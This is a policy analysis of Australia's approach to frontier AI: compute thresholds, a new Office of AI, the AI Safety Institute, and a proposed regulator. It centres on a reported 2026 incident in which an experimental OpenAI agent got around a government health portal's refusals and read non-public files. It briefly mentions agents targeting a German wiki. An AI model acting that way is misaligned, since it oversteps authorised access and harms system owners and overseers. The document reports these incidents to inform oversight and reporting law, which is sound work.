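### Ways around a compute threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that restricting total compute may therefore not confine frontier capabilities to a few developers. Its model assumes that each further increase in compute improves the largest models by less, which lets smaller developers catch up. If this is right, a compute threshold would delay the spread of a new capability, perhaps only briefly, leaving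 some time to test it and prepare for it. The paper cautions that new methods could change this.

A developer can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to do this: fine-tune a smaller, already-trained model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use more compute when the model runs. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect. A law can address some of this by requiring developers to count all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used for its predecessors. But a developer that starts from someone else's published weights may not know the total.

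A company could also stay under the thresholds by splitting a training run across several sites. Four Australian sites of 29 MW each would fall below the 30 MW minimum, and their combined 116 MW would fall below the 150 MW portfolio test. With Blackwell chips, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 days if linking them caused no delay. The sites would lose some time exchanging results, but that loss is shrinking, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), because training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, needs fewer updates between machines. If the company rented the four sites from different owners, no portfolio test would apply. A reporting duty on the developer would cover all of these arrangements, since the developer knows how much compute it used in total, wherever the chips are.

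The compute used to run models (inference) is harder to regulate. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that running models takes about four times as much compute as training them, and expects the ratio to rise. Yet *Beyond Training* finds that every existing threshold counts training compute and that none imposes duties based on inference. In its example, a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length or try many times and pick the best answer. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below both the EU and California thresholds.

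One suggestion in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* is to score models on both, with a weighted sum of logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the weights a and b are equal, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP on each answer gets the same score as one trained with 10²⁶ that uses 10¹⁴. The paper calls the measure imperfect. Customers often decide how long the model works on a question, so the developer can't report a single figure, and the score could change after the regulator has classified the model.

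Data centre rules could be more useful here, because running many copies of a model at once takes many chips. If a model has 100 billion parameters and uses only 10% of the chips' peak speed, since running models is usually less efficient than training them, a 100 MW site of H100s could run about 700,000 copies, each producing 50 tokens a second. A government worried about large numbers of AI agents would have good reason to find out which sites could run them and who rents the space. Sastry and colleagues agree that compute helps to identify the largest users of inference. Tracking compute does little to catch a small group with one dangerous model and a few dozen chips.

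### Models trained abroad

The biggest limit on Australia's training conditions is that they currently apply to almost nobody, because frontier companies train their models elsewhere and Australians use them over the internet. *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health website during training in June 2026. A condition on training in Australia would not have applied to that model.

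A rule about market access can reach data centres abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to models on sale in Europe wherever they were trained. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises such models, and must secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on. The EU can therefore require an American company to secure a data centre in Texas, although European officials will find it much harder to inspect that building than one in Frankfurt.

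Australia moved in the same direction in November 2026. Piper Alderman notes that the proposed safety and security duties would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. The parliamentary committee suggested that laboratories training offshore could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, so Australia would not have to send its own testers to every laboratory. If parliament adopts these duties, the training conditions will matter less for incident reports and independent evaluation. They would still help with early access and physical inspections, which are easier to arrange when the chips are in Australia.

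Australia could also lose access to foreign models, as it briefly did in June 2026 when American export controls limited the most advanced ones to US nationals, according to the Australian Academy of Science. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* proposes using the data centre standards to let American companies build in Australia only if they commit to keeping their models available there. A company that made this commitment in good faith might still have to break it, because a US export order would override its contract with the Australian government.

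## Does a country need a dedicated AI office?

Australia's planned standards involve energy, water, copyright and national security, which different ministers are responsible for. In July 2026 Albanese set up the Office of AI in his own department to turn that work into one set of laws. Earlier that year his government had explained why it did not want a central AI authority. Charlton, in *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*, said it was safer to make every existing agency responsible for AI in its own field. The two positions are compatible, because the new office has no authority over companies. But Charlton wanted to stop agencies from leaving AI to somebody else, while Albanese was worried that they were each dealing with it separately.

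### Australia's Office of AI

The office is part of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), which advises the prime minister and supports cabinet. Besides its coordinating work, the office is to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to PM&C's *Office of AI* page.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *PM&C Organisation Chart* (2026), dated 3 August, lists Fergus Hanson as head of the Office of AI, with one assistant secretary under him. The Office for Women, in the same department, had three assistant secretaries. The Office of AI was less than three weeks old at the time and may have grown since. Neither the chart nor the office's own page gives its staff numbers or budget.

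The office has no statutory powers. Albanese created it by announcement, and Thomsons' *The Office of AI* notes that the announcement came with no AI act or new compliance duties. The office's influence comes from its closeness to the prime minister. When it asks the energy department for a draft, officials there know that he may read it.

The industry department has worked on AI for longer. It wrote the National AI Plan and supports Ayres and Charlton, the two ministers the office works with most closely. It also houses the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Australian Government Directory (2025) lists in the same division as the department's AI policy section. The institute does technical work. *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Wells, Rishworth and colleagues) reports that it has begun safety testing of frontier systems and finished a project with the Gradient Institute on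 the risks of multiple AI agents interacting. It is also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on research that includes alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

If the institute found that a new model could break into hospital software, it could explain the attack to health and cyber security officials, and the industry department could advise its ministers on policy. The Office of AI would matter most if the response needed several ministers to change their plans together. None of the three bodies could order the developer to fix the model.

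The boundaries are less clear in practice. When the office opened, Gilbert + Tobin pointed out that nobody had explained how it would work with the institute, which also has a mandate to support agencies and regulators. Both took part in the government's review of the OpenAI model that broke into a health statistics website. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists the other participants as PM&C, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate and Services Australia.

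### The case for a central office

AI affects almost every ministry. In his July speech, Albanese described AI work under the ministers for energy, employment, education, communications, defence and home affairs, as well as the treasurer and the attorney-general. Soon afterwards, the government published consumer safety priorities, with four ministers leading five pieces of work.

If an AI agent shopping for a customer bought the wrong product and leaked her bank details, the purchase would fall under consumer law, the leak under privacy law, and the agent's design perhaps under the government's planned "digital duty of care". A different minister is responsible for each. Without coordination, the three laws could define an AI agent differently, and a company might have to report the same failure three times.

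In the University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's 'AI in Australia's interest' address* (2026), several academics welcomed the office for this reason. Weatherall said that responsibility had been fragmented and that there was little evidence of coordination with the states.

PM&C was already responsible for coordination. Its organisation chart includes teams for energy, for industry and digital policy, and for relations with the states. The new office adds officials who work on AI full time and a senior person who can take a dispute to the prime minister. The change is modest but useful when a single bill has to cover so many subjects.

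The strongest reason for a central office is that one ministry's decisions about AI can upset another's plans. For example, Anthropic's planned investment depends on clarity about copyright. Gilbert + Tobin report that the company wanted to buy 1.4 gigawatts of Australian data centre capacity. If those data centres ran at 80% of capacity on average, they would use about 9.8 TWh a year, more than twice what all Australia's data centres took from the main grid in 2024. The attorney-general's choice of copyright rule could therefore determine how much new generation the energy minister needs.

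She is considering three models for copyright. Under a statutory licence, AI companies could use works in return for a set payment. Under the second model, they would buy licences through collecting agencies, which act for many creators. The third is the existing system of voluntary deals. The cheapest and quickest model for AI companies may be the one that gives artists the least control, so somebody has to decide how much investment to give up to protect that control.

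An office can set out that choice, but the prime minister and cabinet have to make it. Albanese promised artists control over the use and price of their work in the same speech in which he created the office, before it had advised him. The office also isn't neutral, since one of its jobs is to "unlock" AI training.

Scarce expertise is another argument for centralisation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, told Congress that the people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If the US government struggles to hire one team of testers, Australia can't expect to put a team in every regulator. Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026) found that 104 of the 106 Australian public service agencies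 that had to name a chief AI officer by July had done so. But these officers don't need technical expertise, and their main task is to promote the use of AI.

Testers are scarce, so a shared technical team makes sense, but Australia already has one in its AI Safety Institute (AISI). The scarcity doesn't justify a second central body, though one with different skills, such as drafting laws and negotiating with companies, could be justified.

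A central office could also give companies one place to call. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told the government about the June break-in only in September, by writing to a generic email inbox that officials checked once a day. The Office of AI had existed for about two months by then, so opening an office evidently doesn't ensure that a warning reaches the right person. A phone line staffed around the clock would have saved at most a day or so. The government would need a legal reporting deadline to shorten the three months that OpenAI waited before writing.

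A single contact may be more valuable in negotiations. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, describes AI companies pressing Australian governments for concessions on land, law, energy and water while the states compete to host the companies' data centres. With one lead negotiator, the federal government can stop a company from using one minister's promise to get a further promise from another. But lobbyists also have only one office to win over.

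### The case for existing regulators

Charlton gave two reasons for relying on existing agencies. First, a central authority would have to work in every regulator's field, so it could duplicate their work or encourage them to abandon it. Second, AI changes so quickly that a single AI act could be out of date as soon as parliament passed it. The second reason is an argument against one big law, but only a weak one against a small office that can change its plans every month.

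The first reason is better, because most of the harm AI does today happens where people use it. Middleton describes a supermarket worker with 30 years' experience who received a final warning after an AI monitoring system flagged errors at the checkout. According to the worker's union, the employer had not explained what error rate was acceptable or how anyone checked the system's alerts. A workplace tribunal can judge whether a warning is fair without knowing how the developer trained the model. Medicines regulators have long experience of deciding whether a diagnostic tool is accurate enough for patients.

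Existing laws can also apply to AI without defining it. Chen gives privacy and consumer protection laws as examples in *Australia to establish government AI office to coordinate regulation*. A shop that misleads a customer has broken consumer law whether the false claim came from a chatbot or a salesperson.

If regulators see AI as the central office's problem, they may put off difficult cases. That would be especially harmful in Australia, where the office has no power to take them on. The worker with the unfair warning could complain to both the regulator and the office and still get no help.

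Existing regulators are less well suited to frontier AI. Maddocks' *Commonwealth Government announces Australian Standards for AI* (2026) reports that Charlton distinguishes everyday harms from "structurally novel" risks, such as AI systems that act with little human oversight or pursue goals nobody intended. When a model breaks out of its training environment and into a website, the privacy regulator can investigate what happened to personal records, but no regulator is responsible for overseeing how the developer contained the model. The government's proposal for a separate regulator matters because a coordinating office doesn't fill that gap.

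The federal government already has many AI bodies to coordinate. Besides those described above, it has a National AI Centre, a forum on AI at work for unions and employers, and a reference group on AI and copyright. iTnews' *DTA seeks federal AI oversight committee lead* describes another committee, which will review high-risk uses of AI in the public service. Each has a sensible purpose, but their staff have to spend time briefing one another. The Office of AI will add to that burden unless it can get some of them to merge or stop overlapping.

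Gilbert + Tobin favour keeping the sector regulators and adding a central body to handle problems that cross their boundaries. This seems right for a country with capable regulators, as long as the central body doesn't take over cases those regulators can handle.

A central office is also exposed to politics. Middleton writes that AI policy moved from Ed Husic, the industry minister who had proposed mandatory guardrails, to Ayres and Charlton after Husic lost his post in 2025. By December, the proposal had been dropped. Albanese then took charge in July 2026, shortly before his party's national conference, when some colleagues wanted to offer AI companies legal exemptions and others wanted tight restrictions. An office in his department can get quick decisions while he is interested, but a successor with other priorities could close it without asking parliament.

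Being close to a leader may also make officials less open. According to Bot Mutiny, PM&C led the review of the OpenAI incident, and the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. There may be good security reasons for withholding the findings, but outsiders can't check whether the recommendations follow from what the reviewers found, including any mistakes by the government.

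### What happened with aviation and gene technology

Albanese said Australia should coordinate its approach to AI as it had for civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. In both cases, however, Australia eventually gave officials the legal power to refuse permission.

Parliament passed the Air Navigation Act in 1920, and the government appointed a Controller of Civil Aviation within the defence department. Regulations the following year required pilots to be licensed and aircraft to be certified as airworthy. Aviation had a licensing system almost from the start, not just a coordinating office.

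Coordination with the states took much longer. In 1936 the High Court ruled, in the case of the pilot Henry Goya Henry, that the federal parliament had no general power over flights within a single state, although it could make laws to carry out an international treaty. The government sought the missing power in a 1937 referendum. Most voters agreed, but the proposal failed because it won a majority in only two of the six states. The states then passed matching laws. Albanese's data centre standards may need a similar arrangement, because the federal government's power over electricity and planning is also incomplete.

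Australia relied on voluntary oversight of gene technology throughout the 1990s. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee examined proposed experiments and field trials and advised on their safety, but it had no statutory powers. In 1999 the government set up an interim office in the health portfolio to prepare a law. Parliament passed the Gene Technology Act in 2000, and the Gene Technology Regulator took over in June 2001.

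The regulator is an independent official, and no minister can direct the decision on a particular licence. Anyone who wants to release a genetically modified crop needs a licence. Before granting one, the regulator must assess the risks and consult the public. The regulator can also attach conditions to a licence, send inspectors, and suspend or cancel it. Low-risk laboratory work faces lighter rules. Unlicensed work can be a crime, with up to five years in prison in the most serious cases.

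The Office of AI has none of these powers. It most resembles the interim office of 1999, a small administrative unit that helped design a law and prepared for the body that would enforce it. On that reading, Albanese's comparison is fair, but it applies only to the first step of the gene technology reforms. If the reforms had stopped there, a company could have ignored the interim office.

Gene technology also shows that a specialist body can work alongside existing regulators. The Gene Technology Regulator assesses the risks of a modified organism, while the food standards agency decides whether people may eat it and the medicines regulator deals with drugs made from it. The states also kept some control, and several banned modified canola for years on marketing grounds after the national regulator had found it safe. Rules therefore differed between states despite national licensing. The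 agreement on data centres has likewise not produced a uniform rule on coal and gas.

But AI is harder to license than a crop. A modified plant's traits stay much the same after approval, and it grows in a known field. A developer can update a model every week and offer it to Australians from a data centre overseas. A separate licence for every update or use would overwhelm the regulator. Licensing would be more practical for data centres or very large training runs, which are fewer and easier to find.

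### Central offices in Britain and Ireland

In July 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made Kanishka Narayan minister for AI, with a seat at cabinet meetings, and abolished the technology department on the same day. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* called the two decisions contradictory. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* explains that Narayan has access to senior decision-makers but lacks the spending control of a minister who runs a department.

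Burnham also created an AI taskforce that reports to him. According to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), its chair is the former science minister Patrick Vallance, although Dods names Narayan as its leader. In November, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. These changes gave AI more of the prime minister's attention but also broke up a department only three years old. It is too soon to tell whether decisions have become faster or better.

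Ireland planned a more formal division of work. In 2025 its government named 15 existing bodies to enforce the EU's AI Act and announced a central AI office to coordinate them, act as the country's single point of contact and give them access to shared technical experts. This plan addresses two of the main arguments for centralisation. It also makes regulators less likely to neglect AI, because each keeps its own legal duties. Australia could give its office a similar role supporting regulators, although the AISI already provides some of the technical help.

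### Public support for an AI regulator

Polls suggest Australians want more oversight of AI. The advocacy page *Australian AI Policy White Paper* puts support for a new regulatory body at 86%, but doesn't give the sample or the wording of the question. The figure matches the result of an early 2024 survey of a representative sample of about 1,100 Australians, run by researchers from the University of Queensland and the research group Ready Research. The researchers compared the proposed body to the country's medicines regulator. That comparison suggests a body that can keep a dangerous product off the market, which the Office of AI can't do.

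A larger survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published shortly before Australia's 2025 election, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Middleton reports that it placed Australians among the least trusting of AI. About three-quarters of the Australians surveyed agreed that AI needs regulation, and 30% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. Middleton also cites a January 2026 Minderoo Foundation study, which found that Australians aren't averse to AI innovation but want guardrails.

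This polling took place before the OpenAI break-in became public, so support may be higher now. But the polling is weaker evidence for a new body than the 86% suggests. People tend to agree when a pollster offers them more protection and doesn't mention the cost, and someone who wants regulation might be just as happy with stronger powers for the privacy and consumer regulators. A more informative poll would ask people to choose between strengthening those regulators, creating a new one and setting up an office that only coordinates.

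## Why did Australia decide it also needs an AI regulator?

For most of 2026, Australia's specialist body for frontier AI was an institute that could test models but couldn't order companies to do anything. The government decided to add a regulator after an OpenAI model broke into a government website in June and the company took almost three months to report it.

### The Australian AI Safety Institute

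When Ayres and Charlton announced the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2025, they promised it the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounded like enforcement. The National AI Plan, published about a week later, gave the institute a smaller role. According to the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the institute gives independent advice to existing regulators, which decide whether to act. In his 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton said the institute works with regulators "without being a regulator itself".

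Charlton gave the institute three goals: to test new models and applications, to help agencies and regulators respond to what the tests find, and to shape safe AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. The department distinguishes "upstream" risks from "downstream" harms. Upstream risks come from a model's abilities and the way its developer trained it, such as a skill at breaking into software. Downstream harms affect people who use the model or are affected by its use, such as a patient whose records are leaked. The institute studies both, but sector regulators deal with the downstream harms and are meant to tell the institute about gaps in the law.

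The government committed $29.9 million to set up the institute. Kate Conroy leads it, and its staff include people who have worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise. Charlton said the Australian institute was testing frontier models with technical partners within its first month.

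But it needed developers' consent to run its tests. None of the ministers or regulators it advised had a law written to deal with a company that refused a test or did not disclose a failure.

### The breach of the health statistics portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian eastern time, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, runs this website for researchers to look up health spending.

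According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), OpenAI said the agent was an experimental model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare website. The site also refused some of its requests, but the agent found a way around the blocks. OpenAI said it had not authorised this.

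The agent read public and non-public files, including parts of the site's internal program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or login credentials. The portal held totals for large groups of people. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, as saying it held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) lists three other systems the agent might have affected, at the Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales.

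The direct harm was small. Marles said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). He was more worried that the agent had "scaled the fence" without being asked. An agent that works around a refusal could do the same at a hospital or a power company.

### How the warning reached the government

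OpenAI found the breach in August, while its security team was reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles and didn't mention it. The company emailed Services Australia nine days later.

| Stage | Dates in 2026, Australian time | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
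| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office and the AISI learned of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Until Albanese told the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

More than half of the delay passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. The government's delay was shorter but hard to excuse. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate. Charlton had described the AISI as "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI", yet OpenAI did not write to the institute, which heard about the breach at around the same time as the prime minister's office.

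Services Australia never detected the intrusion on its own. If OpenAI had not searched its old records and disclosed what it found, the government might still not know about it.

### Was OpenAI obliged to report it?

OpenAI seems to have had no legal duty to report the breach to Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliamentary hearings in October that such reports were voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring them, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*.

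Australia's laws on reporting breaches and attacks apply to the victim. An organisation that loses personal information must notify the people affected if serious harm is likely, and operators of critical infrastructure must report attacks on their own systems. Parliament had no reason to require intruders to report themselves, because human intruders would not do it. AI creates a new situation, in which a company may discover that its own model has broken into someone else's system and could report it.

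In early September, OpenAI admitted to a different incident, in which its agents had targeted a German wiki. It said then that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. This is a fair point about the industry, but OpenAI could have disclosed the incident without a standard, and it confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, as Fortune (2026) notes.

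It is less clear whether the breach was a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. Albanese avoided a reporter's question about it, and the federal police said they had neither received a formal report of a crime nor opened an investigation, according to Information Age. One obstacle is that Australia's main offence of unauthorised access applies only to a person who knows the access is unauthorised. A prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI knew in June what the model was doing.

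### From the breach to a regulator

On 24 September, the day Australians learned of the breach, the government ordered a rapid review. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, officials were to examine reporting duties, how agencies share information, what AI companies should have to do during an incident, and whether existing offences and penalties deter such incidents.

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which was already holding an inquiry, sent Albanese early advice in a letter of 12 October signed by its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam. Their main requests, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, were independent safety audits by experts with access to company systems, prompt incident reports with clear deadlines, and monitoring of the risk that people use AI to develop biological weapons.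 Support from both major parties made it easier for the government to go further than it had planned.

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. Many ask agencies only to consider a change. The third, for example, asks the government to consider requiring reports of misaligned behaviour and AI-driven cyber incidents within a set time, but it creates no duty and has no start date. Others would train public servants in AI, disconnect government systems that don't need to be online, and have the AISI work out what capacity it needs for research and testing.

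The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This would remove the need to prove what anyone knew. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, and companies can defend themselves by showing that they had adequate procedures.

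The government also announced the regulator on 10 November. It would enforce six duties for frontier AI companies, and the AISI would carry out the safety assessments. Albanese could add the regulator to the AI bill he was already preparing. He also had a political reason to do so, because he read the American midterm elections that month as a sign that communities would not support AI companies without a "social licence".

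### What the six duties would have changed

Piper Alderman found that each of the six duties matches a recommendation in the committee's October letter. Some of the duties would have made much more difference in June than others.

The duty to have **security controls at every stage of development and deployment** had the best chance of preventing the breach. OpenAI had given an experimental model access to the live internet without its usual safeguards. If the model had worked from a stored copy of public web pages, it could not have reached the portal.

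**Identifying and managing serious risks.** OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done. A company that had identified this risk in advance could have set up an automatic alert for any agent that gets into a system after being refused. But the duty covers only "serious" risks. A developer might plan for biological weapons and attacks on power grids but overlook the risks from a question about skin medicines.

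**Independent evaluation.** Outside testers might have found that the model tended to work around refusals, but only if OpenAI had let them test an internal prototype. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch. Suppose a model breaks into something once in every million tasks. Testers who give it 10,000 tasks have about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, while a developer that runs a billion tasks should expect about 1,000 break-ins, so evaluation before release can't replace monitoring by the developer.

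**Rapid notification of incidents.** OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the breach to tell the government. A 72-hour deadline would have required it to do so by 15 August, 26 days earlier but still 57 days after the break-in. A deadline that runs from discovery gives companies little reason to look for incidents, so they would also need to be required to monitor their models.

Altman conceded that OpenAI had problems with its "protocols", according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. A published safety and security framework could have specified who must contact a foreign government and how soon, and a regulator could have punished OpenAI for ignoring it. OpenAI announced its own framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment about a week before Albanese revealed the breach, but current law allows the company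 to rewrite it at any time.

The duty to respond to updated standards doesn't match any particular failure in June. It addresses the wider problem that the law on break-ins assumed a human intruder. Burke said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly found software flaw and now take about ten hours. A security rule written for the slower pace would be useless today.

None of the six duties would have made Services Australia read its email sooner or protect its website better. The review's other recommendations cover those failures, but it's hard to judge how bad the failures were because the government has kept the full report secret. Marles said it showed that Australia's cyber security agencies were among the best in the world. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* mentions findings that security at the agency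 holding the records fell short of best practice. Both could be true, because the agencies that oversee cyber security do not run the Medicare website.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The committee's final report came out in late November with 46 recommendations, including more money for the AISI and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. Its most ambitious idea for frontier AI is to give evaluators inside the companies "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, as Piper Alderman describes.

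A visiting tester sees only the model that the company hands over. Someone with an employee's access could also read incident logs, follow training runs and ask engineers about odd results. They could not have found one break-in among billions of runs in June, but in August they could have seen OpenAI's internal record of it and called the Australian government the same week.

Other dangerous industries already work this way. The American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants and moves them on after some years so they don't grow too close to the operator. AI companies will worry more about secrecy, because an evaluator who knows how a company trains its models would be valuable to a competitor. Australia also has few people who could do the job, and the big laboratories are mostly in San Francisco and London. The committee suggested that laboratories abroad could meet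 the requirement through other countries' institutes, which would help, provided those institutes get the same access.

### Limited-use protection

A company that must report its own mistakes to a body that can fine it has a reason to report as little as possible, or to avoid looking for them. Australia has already faced this problem with ordinary cyber attacks, and since 2024 "limited-use" rules have restricted how regulators can use information that a victim voluntarily gives to the Australian Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

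In October the committee asked the government to extend these rules to AI companies that voluntarily disclose unauthorised activity. Its final report proposed also protecting information that the law requires them to provide. A regulator could not use that information to penalise a company, but it could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence.

Under this rule, a regulator could not have fined OpenAI for the June breach based on the company's email. It could have used Services Australia's server records if they contained enough evidence, but it would have known to check them only because of the email. The law will have to specify whether evidence that a regulator finds by following up a report counts as independent. If it does, reporting gives companies little protection, and their lawyers will advise them to write short reports. If it doesn't, a company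 could avoid punishment for any incident by reporting it first.

American aviation has a workable compromise in which pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days, though crimes and accidents are excluded. A similar rule for AI could protect only reports that arrive on time. OpenAI, which took 29 days to report, would have lost its protection under any shorter deadline. HeadTopics' account of the November plan suggests the government is considering something similar, with some protection for companies that report promptly. The government's own announcement didn't mention limited use, but the government accepted the review's recommendation to explore the idea.

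### What the law still has to define

The November announcement came without a draft bill, and most of the terms that decide how strict the law will be are still open.

"Frontier AI" has been described only in words so far. The agent in the June breach was a prototype that OpenAI had never sold, so a law that defines frontier AI by the models a company offers to customers could miss the kind of model that prompted it. A definition that covers the company and everything it trains would avoid this.

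An "incident" could mean anything from a successful break-in to an agent's attempt to get around a single refused request. The review calls on the government to explore protections for reports of near misses too, since these show where the next accident might happen. But a company that runs a billion tasks with one near miss per 100,000 would have 10,000 to report. It would make more sense to require immediate reports of successful break-ins and a regular summary of the rest.

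The government has not defined "rapidly". Operators of Australian critical infrastructure must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and others within 72 hours. Either limit seems feasible for an AI company, as long as the first report can be brief. The time limit could start when an engineer first notices something odd, or when the company's lawyers agree that it was an incident, which can be weeks later.

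The government hasn't set a figure for the "significant penalties" either. Under Australia's privacy law, the maximum is the greatest of $50 million, three times the benefit from the breach, or 30% of turnover during the breach. Only a penalty tied to turnover would be much of a threat to the largest AI companies. Piper Alderman points out that the government also hasn't decided whether directors or senior officers could be personally liable.

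The duties would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, wherever they train their models. That covers OpenAI, which has customers there and a planned data centre in Sydney, so the regulator could act against its Australian business. It is less clear what the regulator could do about a foreign laboratory with no business in Australia. Its agent could break into the same website, and Australia would have to rely on the laboratory's own government to act.

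### Criticism of the plan

The companies the law would bind have objected less than expected, perhaps because the hard details are missing. Justin Allen of the cyber security firm Huntress called the plan a positive step and said well-run organisations already report incidents quickly and let outsiders test their systems. The opposition also welcomed the plan, but its cyber security spokesman, Aaron Violi, wanted safeguards that don't stifle innovation.

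The process drew more complaints. Cabinet approved the plan only on the morning of the announcement, and government sources would not confirm that they had consulted AI companies. HeadTopics' article on the review warns that threatening executives with prison could put companies off building data centres in Australia. That worry seems premature, because the government has only promised to look at options. The article also says the criminal law will probably change slowly, because two departments and the federal police have to agree on the changes.

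Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, said that laws work only when capable people put them into practice, and asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society wants minimum qualifications for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents. Its criticism is probably the most useful, because a regulator that relied on the companies' own engineers to explain a breach would be in much the same position as the government was in September. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, 12 days after its email.

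Other critics doubt that new law should come first. Maurice Chiodo, an Australian mathematician who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing the laws they have, such as those against breaking into computers. If the police had investigated and prosecutors had concluded that they could not charge OpenAI, parliament would know which gap in the law to close. In a dissent from the committee's report, Senator Pocock similarly called for enforcing existing copyright protections.

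Until the bill becomes law, an AI company whose model breaks into an Australian website can decide whether to tell anyone, unless another law applies.

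## What can the UK AI Security Institute do?

Australia's safety institute follows the example of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is older and much better funded. UK AISI regularly tests American companies' models before their release, but it too relies on developers' consent and can't make them hand over a model. If its testers find a dangerous flaw, they can tell the developer, ministers and sometimes the public, but they can't make the developer fix the flaw or postpone the launch.

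### History, budget and staff

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023 at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025), the institute originally aimed to explore all the risks of AI, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of it.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, changed the name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud, and would run a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its work wouldn't change. This was true of the most extreme risks, since the institute still studies whether people could lose control of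 AI systems, but not of problems such as biased recruitment tools.

The new name may also have helped with hiring. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that he was sure the name had affected the institute's ability to attract particular kinds of talent (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He added that the institute's new leaders had experience of national security assessments.

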